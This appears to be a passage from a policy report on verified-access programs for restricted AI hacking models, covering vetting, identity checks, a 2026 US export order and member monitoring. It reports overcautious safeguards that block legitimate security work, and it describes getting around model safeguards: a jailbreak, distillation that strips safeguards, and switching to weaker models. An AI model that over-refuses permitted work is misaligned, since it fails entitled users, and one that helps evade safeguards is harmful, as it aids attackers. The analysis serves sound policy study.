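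The same group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It stole keys from an AI vendor, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model, all of which failed. Anthropic has seen other groups seek restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programs, so adversaries consider these programs worth attacking.

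### Outsiders inside Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, members of a private Discord channel got into the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the guess also drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group used the model continuously, though reportedly not for attacks, and still had access about two weeks later.

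The group never applied to Glasswing, so it never faced the demanding selection process. In terms of the failures seen with hacking tools, this combined an insider's access with leaked information, and more thorough vetting of Glasswing's members would have made no difference. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. It also said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorized access, which suggests but doesn't prove that its own monitoring hadn't caught the group first.

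### Figures that would measure the programs

The September report is mildly reassuring about restricted models. Apart from one case of copying, none of its misuse cases involved Mythos-class models or Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. But Project Glasswing had only about 200 members by the summer. Even if 0.17% of them had been adversaries, the same share as among those admitted to the invented program described earlier, one would expect fewer than one, so finding none is compatible with either good or mediocre screening. The hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic describes none of those attackers as a verified member. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a count of all misuse.

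The numbers of fraudulent accounts can't be used to estimate pass rates either, because they leave out failed attempts. Outsiders would need developers to publish the numbers of successful and failed attempts for each tier.

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Applications, by kind of applicant and country | How many people each pass rate applies to, and who doesn't apply at all |
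| Refusals, by reason, with the results of later applications | Whether the check mostly stops suspected deception or missing paperwork |
| Revocations, by reason and time since approval | How long unwanted members keep access |
| Confirmed misuse, split into false identity, hidden loyalty, insiders and stolen accounts | Which kind of check failed, and whether stricter vetting could have helped |
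| Members exempt from data retention | How much misuse the developer could have missed |

Publishing them carries some risk, because an adversary could use them to look for the most lenient tier. Annual totals with broad reasons would reveal less than the detailed rules both companies already publish.

Even complete figures would not include adversaries nobody has caught. Random audits could find some, but they would have to be large. The invented program has about 8 well-resourced adversaries among its 7,300 members, so investigators would need to examine roughly 2,300 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one. They would still have to recognize that member as an adversary. Disguised applications like GAO's are more efficient, because a developer could use 20 of them to tell a pass rate of 80% from one of 20%.

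### Models that anyone can download

An adversary that can download a good enough model has no reason to apply for verified access. It can run the model on its own computers, where no developer can read its prompts or end its access, and it can remove many of the model's refusals with further training. Lichtenberg notes that many Chinese laboratories release their models more openly than American ones do.

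An applicant gains from admission only the improvement over the best model it can already use. As free models get better, that gain shrinks for everyone, but some applicants stop applying sooner than others. Suppose a free model provides 90% of the value of access to both the state-backed group and the independent researcher in the earlier example. The group's remaining gain is $1 million, well above its $200,000 cost of applying, but the researcher's is $2,000, less than her $5,000 cost. The group would keep applying until the free model provided more than 98% of the value. Better free models could leave a program with a less trustworthy pool of applicants, although the people who stop applying lose less than they would have before.

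The calculation leaves out the need for secrecy, which should make a downloaded model more attractive to a spy than to a researcher. But one Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned ran a model on an internal network and still used Claude as well while building software to plan attacks on air defenses, evidently because Claude seemed worth the risk of exposure.

Adversaries also combine models to get around restrictions. The reseller that served life scientists kept using Claude but used a more permissive competitor for requests Claude would refuse. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different models at different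 stages of their work. A program that blocks one step of an operation does little to stop it if another model will do that step.

Copying could eventually make restricted capabilities free as well. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model distilled from a leading model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the leading model's safeguards don't carry over. The company has an obvious interest in that finding, and it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If the finding is right, though, a laboratory could use ordinary accounts to build and release a model with some of the abilities that access programs restrict. Verification would then protect only a temporary lead, and its value would depend on how many flaws defenders fix before free models gain similar abilities.

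## Legitimate users the checks keep out

A company can count the honest applicants it refused by mistake if it later discovers the mistakes, but not the people who read the requirements and never apply. Economists have studied such people mainly in welfare programs, where governments also want to attract one kind of applicant and discourage another.

### Who gives up when applying is a burden

In 2011 the Indonesian government was extending a cash program for very poor families to new areas. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to compare two ways of choosing recipients in 400 villages (*Self-Targeting*, 2016). The program paid about $130 a year for six years and targeted roughly the poorest 5% of households. Officials can't easily observe how much a family lives on, so they used a test of about 30 visible facts, such as the roof material and whether the family owned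 a motorbike.

In 200 randomly chosen villages, officials listed likely candidates, tested them in interviews at home and enrolled everyone who passed. In the other 200, families who wanted the money had to go to a registration site and take the same test there. Applying this way meant traveling up to a few kilometers, waiting a few hours and losing about half a day's work.

Recipients in villages where people had to apply were poorer, consuming 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere, or 18 to 19% less in a larger sample. The small burden of applying also reduced both kinds of error. Of the poorest households, 16% received benefits where they had to apply and 7% where officials came to them. In the better-off half of the population, which should have received nothing, the shares were 1% and 2.5%.

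Alatas and colleagues think it worked because families could guess their chances. The test was imprecise, and a family with more than twice the qualifying income might still have a 5 to 10% chance of passing. Most such families apparently didn't think that chance was worth half a day spent applying. About 60% of the very poor applied, compared with 38% of all households.

Making registration more burdensome brought no further improvement. Where the registration site was farther away, fewer people applied, but rich and poor dropped out in similar proportions. An earlier draft of *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that requiring both spouses to attend didn't help either. Even the better method missed 84% of the poorest households.

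Deshpande and Li (2019) found in *Who Is Screened Out?* that making American disability benefits harder to apply for made selection worse. They studied 118 closures of Social Security Administration field offices, which help people apply but don't decide whose condition is serious enough to qualify. They compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office closed several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%.

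In an average zip code, this meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer recipients per quarter. If the closures affected only whether people applied, nearly four in five of those who gave up would have qualified, compared with about half of all applicants before the closures. Some of the difference may instead come from people who still applied but did it badly without help. Either way, the losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

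Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to the longer drive, 54% to congestion at neighboring offices, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. The average walk-in wait grew by less than five minutes, and processing took 3.4 days longer, so fairly small delays were enough to make many people give up. By the government's standard for who should receive benefits, the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, but they did more good than harm if only people with the most severe conditions deserve benefits.

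In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested how making a benefit easier to claim affects enrollment. They identified about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP, the federal food benefit, but weren't enrolled. A random third received a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving a number to call. Another third received almost the same letter, but callers got help with the whole application. The rest received nothing. After nine months, 6% of those who received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those offered help.

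The people who enrolled because of the letters were less needy than those who enrolled without one. They qualified for smaller benefits and had been less ill. The hurdles had apparently deterred the less needy, as the theory of hurdles predicts. But about 70% of those who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. The letters may have missed people whom a visit would have reached.

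### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from differences in the kind of burden. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the standard theory's prediction reverses if applying takes mental effort instead of time. Half a day in line costs a well-paid worker more in lost wages than a poor one, but a complicated form is hardest for people who are ill or read poorly, the people a disability program is meant to help.

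Indonesia also compared applications with a system in which officials visited families and automatically enrolled those who passed a poverty test, which is different from adding paperwork to a program that already takes applications. Asking families to apply added information that the test lacked, because among families who looked equally poor on the test, the poorer ones were more likely to apply. The closest comparison to added paperwork was the longer trip, which didn't improve selection.

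An AI access program can benefit from the Indonesian effect only if applicants can judge their chances. In the invented program described earlier, opportunists passed 5% of the time and constrained users 40%. Suppose that applying takes work worth $150 and that access is worth $2,000 to either of them. The opportunist can expect a gain of $100 before counting that work, so he stays away, while the constrained user can expect $800 and applies. But if she wrongly believes that her chance is also 5%, she stays away too. Published criteria can help her avoid this mistake. The work of applying doesn't deter a well-resourced adversary, who has an 80% chance of gaining access worth $10 million. The welfare studies didn't involve anyone who could buy a better identity, so they are a better guide to honest users and opportunists than to states.

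### Missing papers and unwanted customers

Some honest people can't meet a requirement. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Roughly half were children, and few of the adults probably look for flaws in software, so the figure greatly overstates how many people AI access programs exclude for lack of ID.

Having the wrong kind of evidence is probably a more common problem. When Anthropic asks for photo ID, it accepts only original government documents, such as a passport, driver's license or identity card. A refugee may have only other papers. Anthropic also tells applicants that the name on their evidence should match the person or organization it is verifying. Many people who hunt for software flaws publish under a pseudonym, and they may have to link it to their legal name before that work counts as evidence.

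Besides refusing individuals, banks have dropped whole classes of customers, a practice called de-risking. They often drop charities that work in war zones and companies that send migrants' money home. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, about two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and about 6% had lost an account. Banks have also cut ties with each other. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent banks, which make international payments for other banks, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Low profits and fear of fines were both part of the reason.

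A bank can drop a class of customers even if it thinks few of them are dishonest. Suppose each honest customer earns the bank $100, a money launderer costs it $1 million in fines, and one customer in 1,000 is a launderer. Serving 1,000 customers then brings in about $100,000 and costs $1 million, so the bank refuses all of them, including 999 honest ones. Screening them for the launderer would make financial sense only if a good check cost less than the $100 the bank earns from each honest customer.

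AI companies have a similar incentive. An independent researcher on a monthly plan brings in little money, and one disastrous misuse could cost the company far more than all such researchers pay. A large bank or software company pays enough to justify a careful review. Even a company that wants to help small defenders will therefore find it cheaper to check large ones.

### What four honest applicants can get

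The table applies the two companies' published rules, as of early December 2026, to four kinds of applicant. It gives the most that each can reasonably expect, and approval isn't certain for any of them.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent researcher** | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue, with no looser safeguards on the newest models |
| **Testing firm founded six months ago** | Defense Access; Red Team Access only with outside recognition in the firm's own name | May apply for Daybreak Red, subject to OpenAI's judgment |
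| **Volunteer maintainer of free software** | Defense Access, for that person only | Daybreak Blue, on the same terms as the researcher |
| **Hospital security team in a poor country** | Defense Access, if it has the required security measures | May apply for either tier, subject to OpenAI's judgment |

The independent researcher does better with Anthropic. Defense Access includes the Mythos models and lets her confirm that a flaw is real. Anthropic also counts bug bounty work she does for herself as internal use, which needs no further approval. But penetration testing and exploit development are open only to organizations. If a client hires her, the work counts as external use and requires a separate application naming a company officer who signs off, which may be difficult for someone without a company.

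The route for small testing firms requires a registration at least a year old, so a six-month-old firm can't use it even if its founders have 20 years of experience. The firm can qualify sooner with a recent credit in the CVE list of software flaws, but the credit must name the firm, so flaws the founders reported earlier under their own names don't seem to count. This requirement is one of the fairer ones because it depends on skill more than money, though a firm whose clients keep their flaws confidential may never earn a public credit.

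The firm can get Defense Access in the meantime, but it needs separate approval for external work before using it for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on that approval in about a week. A founder working alone cannot qualify through the small-firm route, because it requires two certified testers.

Volunteer maintainers probably lose the least, because much of their work is fixing code. Anthropic says people don't need its program to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts. However, many free software projects aren't legal entities, so they have no registration number and can't apply as organizations. Each maintainer has to buy a plan, show an ID and get approved individually.

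The hospital's difficulties depend more on money and staff than on its country. Anthropic accepts national identity cards, and its published rules for the program don't list nationalities, although nobody can apply from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. But Anthropic also requires organizations to have security measures that take staff time to set up, including, from December 15, login methods that resist phishing. A hospital with one overworked administrator may not have these measures, and it may need the help more than a well-run company that already has them.

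To test its own defenses by attacking them, the hospital would also need evidence of a formal security program and of its testers' skill. A certificate in offensive security typically costs several hundred to a few thousand dollars, a minor expense for a firm in London but one that can be months of pay in a poor country. The hospital could submit other evidence of skill instead, such as published research or a redacted test report from its own team, but it would still need the security program.

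Some organizations are also kept out for technical reasons. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't use the access program until Anthropic finishes a system for storing data in infrastructure that customers control. In the meantime, they can apply through another service if their employer allows it.

### Delays and complaints

Almost all the public evidence about honest users of the AI programs is anecdotal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many honest applicants it refuses, and nobody appears to have surveyed people who were refused or never applied.

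Some of the better evidence comes from the developers' own admissions. Anthropic's Red Team reviews have slipped past their target, though it doesn't say how far, and it warns approved members that the model may still block work their tier allows. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative. Fable passed some requests about hacking and biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and those requests could include legitimate security work.

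Before Mythos had formal access criteria, personal contact mattered. Axios reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had by then admitted more than 200 companies and governments. Lobbying is easy for a large company with a sales contact at Anthropic. The published tiers are better for applicants without connections, because they can at least find out which evidence to collect.

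These reports show that honest users face delays and mistaken blocks, but not how often. People who complain in public may have had unusually bad experiences, and the reports leave out people who gave up without complaining.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The widest exclusion of 2026 came from the US government and was unrelated to anyone's application. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

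Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to LBC, a British broadcaster.

The order didn't explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government didn't publish its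 evidence, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the jailbreak.

The order's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for particular activities. The department has often done this to stop sales of chip technology to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented because the order covered every foreign national anywhere in the world and applied to models that had faced no export controls before.

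European officials objected within days, as Euronews reported on June 14 in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The order also affected security organizations unequally. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost access, though it is very unlikely to be a front company. Constantin observed that access depended on the export rule, not merit.

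Large American institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to release it to more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 and return Fable 5 to general use (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*).

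The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

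ENISA waited much longer, gaining access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (September 10, 2026). The order lasted less than three weeks, so it can explain only part of that delay.

Nationality is a poor guide to intent. Nearly all foreign users of a public model are honest, and the smuggling cases show that an American address doesn't guarantee an honest buyer. This episode was worse for Americans because Anthropic evidently had no reliable way to separate them from other users at short notice. If it had already checked every user's nationality, it could have kept serving some honest users despite a blunt order. But those checks would also have made a bar on foreigners easier to enforce and perhaps easier to keep in place.

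### The White House list of trusted partners

In June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which developers can offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The same month, according to Sobhan, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

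In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, because a government can influence who gets early access to a model without formally approving its release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

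The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it made public. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were big ones, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

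Companies in the trusted partner program can use the most advanced models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported confusion about how the program works. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

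The program's current status is unclear. The White House doesn't appear to have published a list of members, criteria for joining or a way to appeal. Anthropic at least states in its rules which of its tiers the government helps to review.

Secret criteria remove the useful effect that Alatas and colleagues found in Indonesia. Applicants can't estimate their chances or work out what evidence to collect, so those with lobbyists or contacts in Washington are the most likely to persist. Secrecy does make it harder for an adversary to prepare a convincing application, but a well-resourced adversary can also hire a lobbyist, which a volunteer maintainer can't afford to do.

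### What the developers offer instead

Both companies have tried to reach people who lack institutional backing, and individuals can join the lower tiers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is soon enough for applicants who plan ahead, if it meets that target. But two days is a long wait for a hospital already under attack, so organizations need to apply before they have an emergency, and those most likely to do so already employ security staff.

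AI companies can supply money more easily than credentials. OpenAI pledged $10 million in usage credits for defenders when it launched its program in February. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. This support helps people who meet the requirements but can't pay for the models, but it doesn't help those excluded because they lack an affiliation, unless an established group shares its access or does the work for them.

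Scanning services avoid the identity problem more simply, because the user never controls the restricted model. Anthropic's service is for businesses, but OpenAI has offered free scans to widely used open-source projects. Companies that give away scans naturally start with popular projects, so they are more likely to overlook a small library maintained by one volunteer, even though it may matter just as much if larger programs depend on it.

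The developers' best argument is that their general models already do most of what an honest user needs. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can still use those models to find and repair flaws. Anthropic made a similar point against the June order, saying that defenders use this level of ability every day. The argument is strong for the maintainer and fairly strong for the hospital. It is weak for the independent researcher or new firm that tests systems by attacking them, because OpenAI's general model completed hardly any of the most advanced security requests in the company's August test, even with Blue access.

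## What each kind of check can detect

Every check places some burden on honest applicants, so it matters what each one can detect. Access programs use several checks, and each tests something narrow, such as whether a passport is genuine or a company exists. None can directly establish whether an applicant means harm.

### Photo identification and a live selfie

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) describes the three parts of a remote identity check. Software looks for signs that the document is forged, compares the photo on it with the user's selfie, and tries to confirm that the selfie shows a live person and not, for example, a picture of one (liveness detection). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems for each part separately in a series that began in 2025.

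Document checks did worst. DHS gave seven systems genuine identity documents from Maryland and California, along with forgeries from a government laboratory. One system rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. By the pass-rate rule, the second system makes matters worse. If 1% of the documents it received were forgeries, forgeries would make up more than 3% of those it accepted. This is adverse selection in the strict sense, though a company that tested the system first would probably not buy it.

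DHS tested 12 document systems in an earlier round but withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters. An official called them "quite large", as Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports. Results depended on which state issued the document and which phone took the picture, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. So an honest applicant could fail because of an old phone. The 2025 test covered only two states' documents, so it is a poor guide to how these systems handle passports or foreign identity cards.

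Matching faces works much better. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system wrongly accepted impostors 11 times as often when they belonged to the same demographic group as the real person. Shufti, one of the better vendors, said its system wrongly matched only 50 of 250,000 pairs of people from the same group, or one in 5,000. However, three systems failed to recognize genuine users more than half the time.

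Liveness detection fell in between. The best passive system, which only analyzes the image, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active system, which asks the user to do something, accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of real users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

The table counts the systems that met the department's minimum standard for each kind of error.

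| Part of the check | Systems tested | Stopped enough fakes or impostors | Accepted enough genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Face match | 16 | At least 10, but only 7 did acceptably against demographically similar impostors | At least 10 |
| Liveness, passive | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Liveness, active | 6 | 3 | 2 |

An honest user must pass all three parts, so small error rates add up. If each part independently rejected 5% of honest users, the whole check would reject about 14% of them.

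A test of complete systems found rates close to that. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial services on 3,991 people recruited with the General Services Administration, a US federal agency. The participants photographed their IDs and themselves on their own phones. Four services wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of them, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One of the four rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. The service with the lowest error rate treated all the groups about equally.

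Real services might reject fewer people than this, because participants didn't learn whether they had failed and so couldn't retake a blurred photo. But the results leave out people who gave up partway through, and everyone in the study had an ID to photograph. Fatima and colleagues also included no impostors, so we can't tell from their figures whether the stricter services were better at stopping fraud.

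All these error rates concern false identities, but an adversary may not need one. An opportunist can pass with a genuine driver's license, and an intelligence service employs plenty of people with genuine passports. The check does little more than record the names of such applicants.

### North Korean workers with American identities

For years, North Korea's government has earned money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The Justice Department said the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million.

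KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to recognize fraud, described in July 2024 how it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. It had interviewed him four times by video and run a background check, which found nothing wrong because it covered the American whose identity he had stolen. The interviewers confirmed that his face matched the photo on his application, but he had supplied that photo himself. KnowBe4 discovered the deception after security software detected malware on the work laptop it had sent him.

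Each check returned a correct result, but for the wrong person or the wrong photo. Comparing a live face with a genuine government document is meant to prevent this, so the case partly supports the stricter checks that access programs use. It also shows that a state will supply skilled, patient applicants in large numbers. Like the smuggling cases, though, the figure of 309 companies counts only failures, and nobody knows how many employers turned such workers away.

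### Company registration and ownership

The experiments with shell companies showed that registration proves little about the people behind a company. A reviewer learns more from a reliable record of the owners, but only some countries have one.

The US Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, was meant to stop people from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. From January 2024, it required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, though lawsuits soon interrupted the reporting. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies and issued an interim rule exempting them, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). In August 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, made the exemption permanent and announced that it would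 delete the information Americans had already reported.

The exemption took effect on August 14 and remains in force in December 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need to name only their foreign owners. A federal appeals court upheld the act itself in December 2025, and a petition for Supreme Court review was pending when Morrison Foerster wrote in August.

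AI companies lose fairly little from this, because the database was never public and the law opened it mainly to government agencies and banks. Its most likely use in an AI case would have been to help investigators trace a front company after an incident. It also recorded only a company's owners, not the customers it bought for. An accurate report from Hao Global, the Houston firm that smuggled chips, would have named its owner but not its customers in China.

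The separate 2016 Treasury rule still requires banks to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. Since February 2026, however, banks have had to do this only for a customer's first account, unless new facts cast doubt on the information they already have or their own risk procedures call for another check. An AI company that treats a business bank account as a sign of honesty may therefore be relying on a check done years ago.

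Britain moved in the opposite direction and, since November 18, 2025, has required company directors and people with significant control to verify their identity with Companies House, the government's company registrar. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that the second group includes anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes and anyone who influences key decisions without formally owning a share. The registrar phased in the requirement over a year. Around 90% of live companies had completed the process by the end of the phase-in, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026).

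Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that on November 11, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual filing, and another 11.4% were on a route toward compliance or enforcement. In September, the Insolvency Service announced its first prosecutions of directors over the duty to verify (*Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026).

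These figures measure how many companies completed the check, not how many false identities it stopped. The check should at least prevent entries like that of the director who gave his address as Heaven. It can't detect a nominee, who can pass using their own real identity. Verification is a small burden for an honest founder with a passport and a phone, but a foreign founder whose documents the system can't read may have to pay an agent to do it.

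The third measure uses ownership to decide who is barred. The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a license. Until September 2025, a listed company's subsidiary escaped these controls if it was a separate legal entity and wasn't listed itself. The department then extended the controls to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, but suspended the new rule that November after a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027, so the rule isn't in force as of December 2026.

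Some sellers have to trace ownership anyway. The November chip rule treats a data center's customer as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the customer is in Singapore, as Morrison Foerster explains.

An ownership rule catches a subsidiary that appears in its parent's accounts, but it is much less effective against a shell company like the one behind MiniMax's reseller. It also burdens honest companies unequally. A firm with two founders can name its owners in minutes, while one with many foreign investors may have to pay a lawyer to trace each chain of ownership.

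### Asking the issuer

In GAO's tests, the one seller that confirmed a license with the regulator stopped the sale, but one case is too few to establish an error rate.

Anthropic uses a version of this. It asks applicants to link to evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification body's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. When no public link exists, applicants can upload the full, dated document. This helps people certified by bodies without an online directory, but the reviewer has to judge a document again unless they contact the issuer.

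Confirming a credential with its issuer leaves a forger almost no chance of passing, but it does not hinder an adversary whose credentials are genuine. Honest applicants face little delay if their issuer answers promptly. Those who depend on a slow office abroad, or whose certificate carries a former name, may wait much longer.

### Work records and interviews

A certificate in offensive security shows that someone passed an exam, and a credit for reporting a software flaw shows that someone found one. Both are better evidence of skill than of intent, as the insiders with genuine careers in security showed. Nobody appears to have measured how often false or misleading work records pass this kind of review.

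Evidence of client work addresses purpose more directly, because a company that attacks people without permission has no real clients to vouch for it. But test reports are confidential because they describe a client's weaknesses, so Anthropic accepts redacted ones. If the redactions cover the client's name, the reviewer can't contact the client, who is the only party able to confirm that the test was authorized. A client reference avoids this problem if the client is willing to disclose that it needed the test.

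Interviews let a reviewer ask about inconsistencies that a form would not reveal. Strategic Cyber doubted that a small police department would want an attack tool, and this led it to discover a hacked email account. But KnowBe4's four interviews did not expose its applicant, probably because he was a competent engineer applying for an engineering job. Site visits worked well for detecting GAO's empty offices, but allegedly worked poorly for detecting dummy servers in a warehouse.

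The company doing the checking does most of the work. If an interview took two hours including preparation, 10,000 applicants would need 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time reviewers for a year. A company can do this for its most powerful tier but hardly for every student and volunteer. Interviews also favor applicants who speak the reviewer's language well, whether or not they are honest.

### Watching what members do

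Entry checks examine evidence the applicant has prepared. An adversary can spend months preparing it and needs to present it only once. Controls after admission examine conduct, which is harder to stage because adversaries gain nothing from access until they use the model for something the company wants to stop. KnowBe4 found its fake engineer through his conduct after admission, and Anthropic found most of the fraudulent accounts it has described in the same way.

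Monitoring also comes closer to meeting the separation condition, because the risk of losing access for misuse falls mainly on people who plan to misuse it, while forms and fees burden everyone who applies.

Conduct can still be ambiguous, because the same request may come from a penetration tester or a criminal. Information from the application helps reviewers interpret it. If a member said that it tests hospital software, a reviewer has reason to ask questions when it starts working on a bank's payment system. Entry checks can therefore be useful even when they exclude nobody, because monitors can compare members' conduct with what they said in their applications.

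Some monitoring is possible without reading what customers write. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies renting out computing power keep records, verify customers and cut off those who break the rules. They argued that billing and basic technical data would probably show how much computing a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running one. Learning more detailed facts, such as what data the model was trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data.

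AI developers face a similar limit. The number and timing of requests can reveal a reseller or an attempt to copy the model, but a developer can detect a single request for an exploit only if a person or program reads it.

Anthropic therefore retains members' data by default. Retention is unusually sensitive for security work because the stored conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't yet repaired, which a thief could exploit. Some firms also sign contracts that forbid them to share such details with anyone, so retention can be as much of a barrier for them as a missing certificate.

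The customer-controlled storage that Anthropic is developing should ease the confidentiality problem. But a front company would then be storing the evidence against itself, so the storage's usefulness depends on whether a member could delete or withhold that evidence.

### Limiting the damage

Other controls reduce the harm that an unwanted member or a thief can do before anyone notices. User limits keep access from spreading inside an organization. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, members can add only people from the team named in the application, and every administrator counts toward the limit. If an organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access to the program until it complies again. Unlike most of the entry requirements, user limits will hardly affect small firms. However, a limit of 25 users doesn't stop a single trusted person from copying the results.

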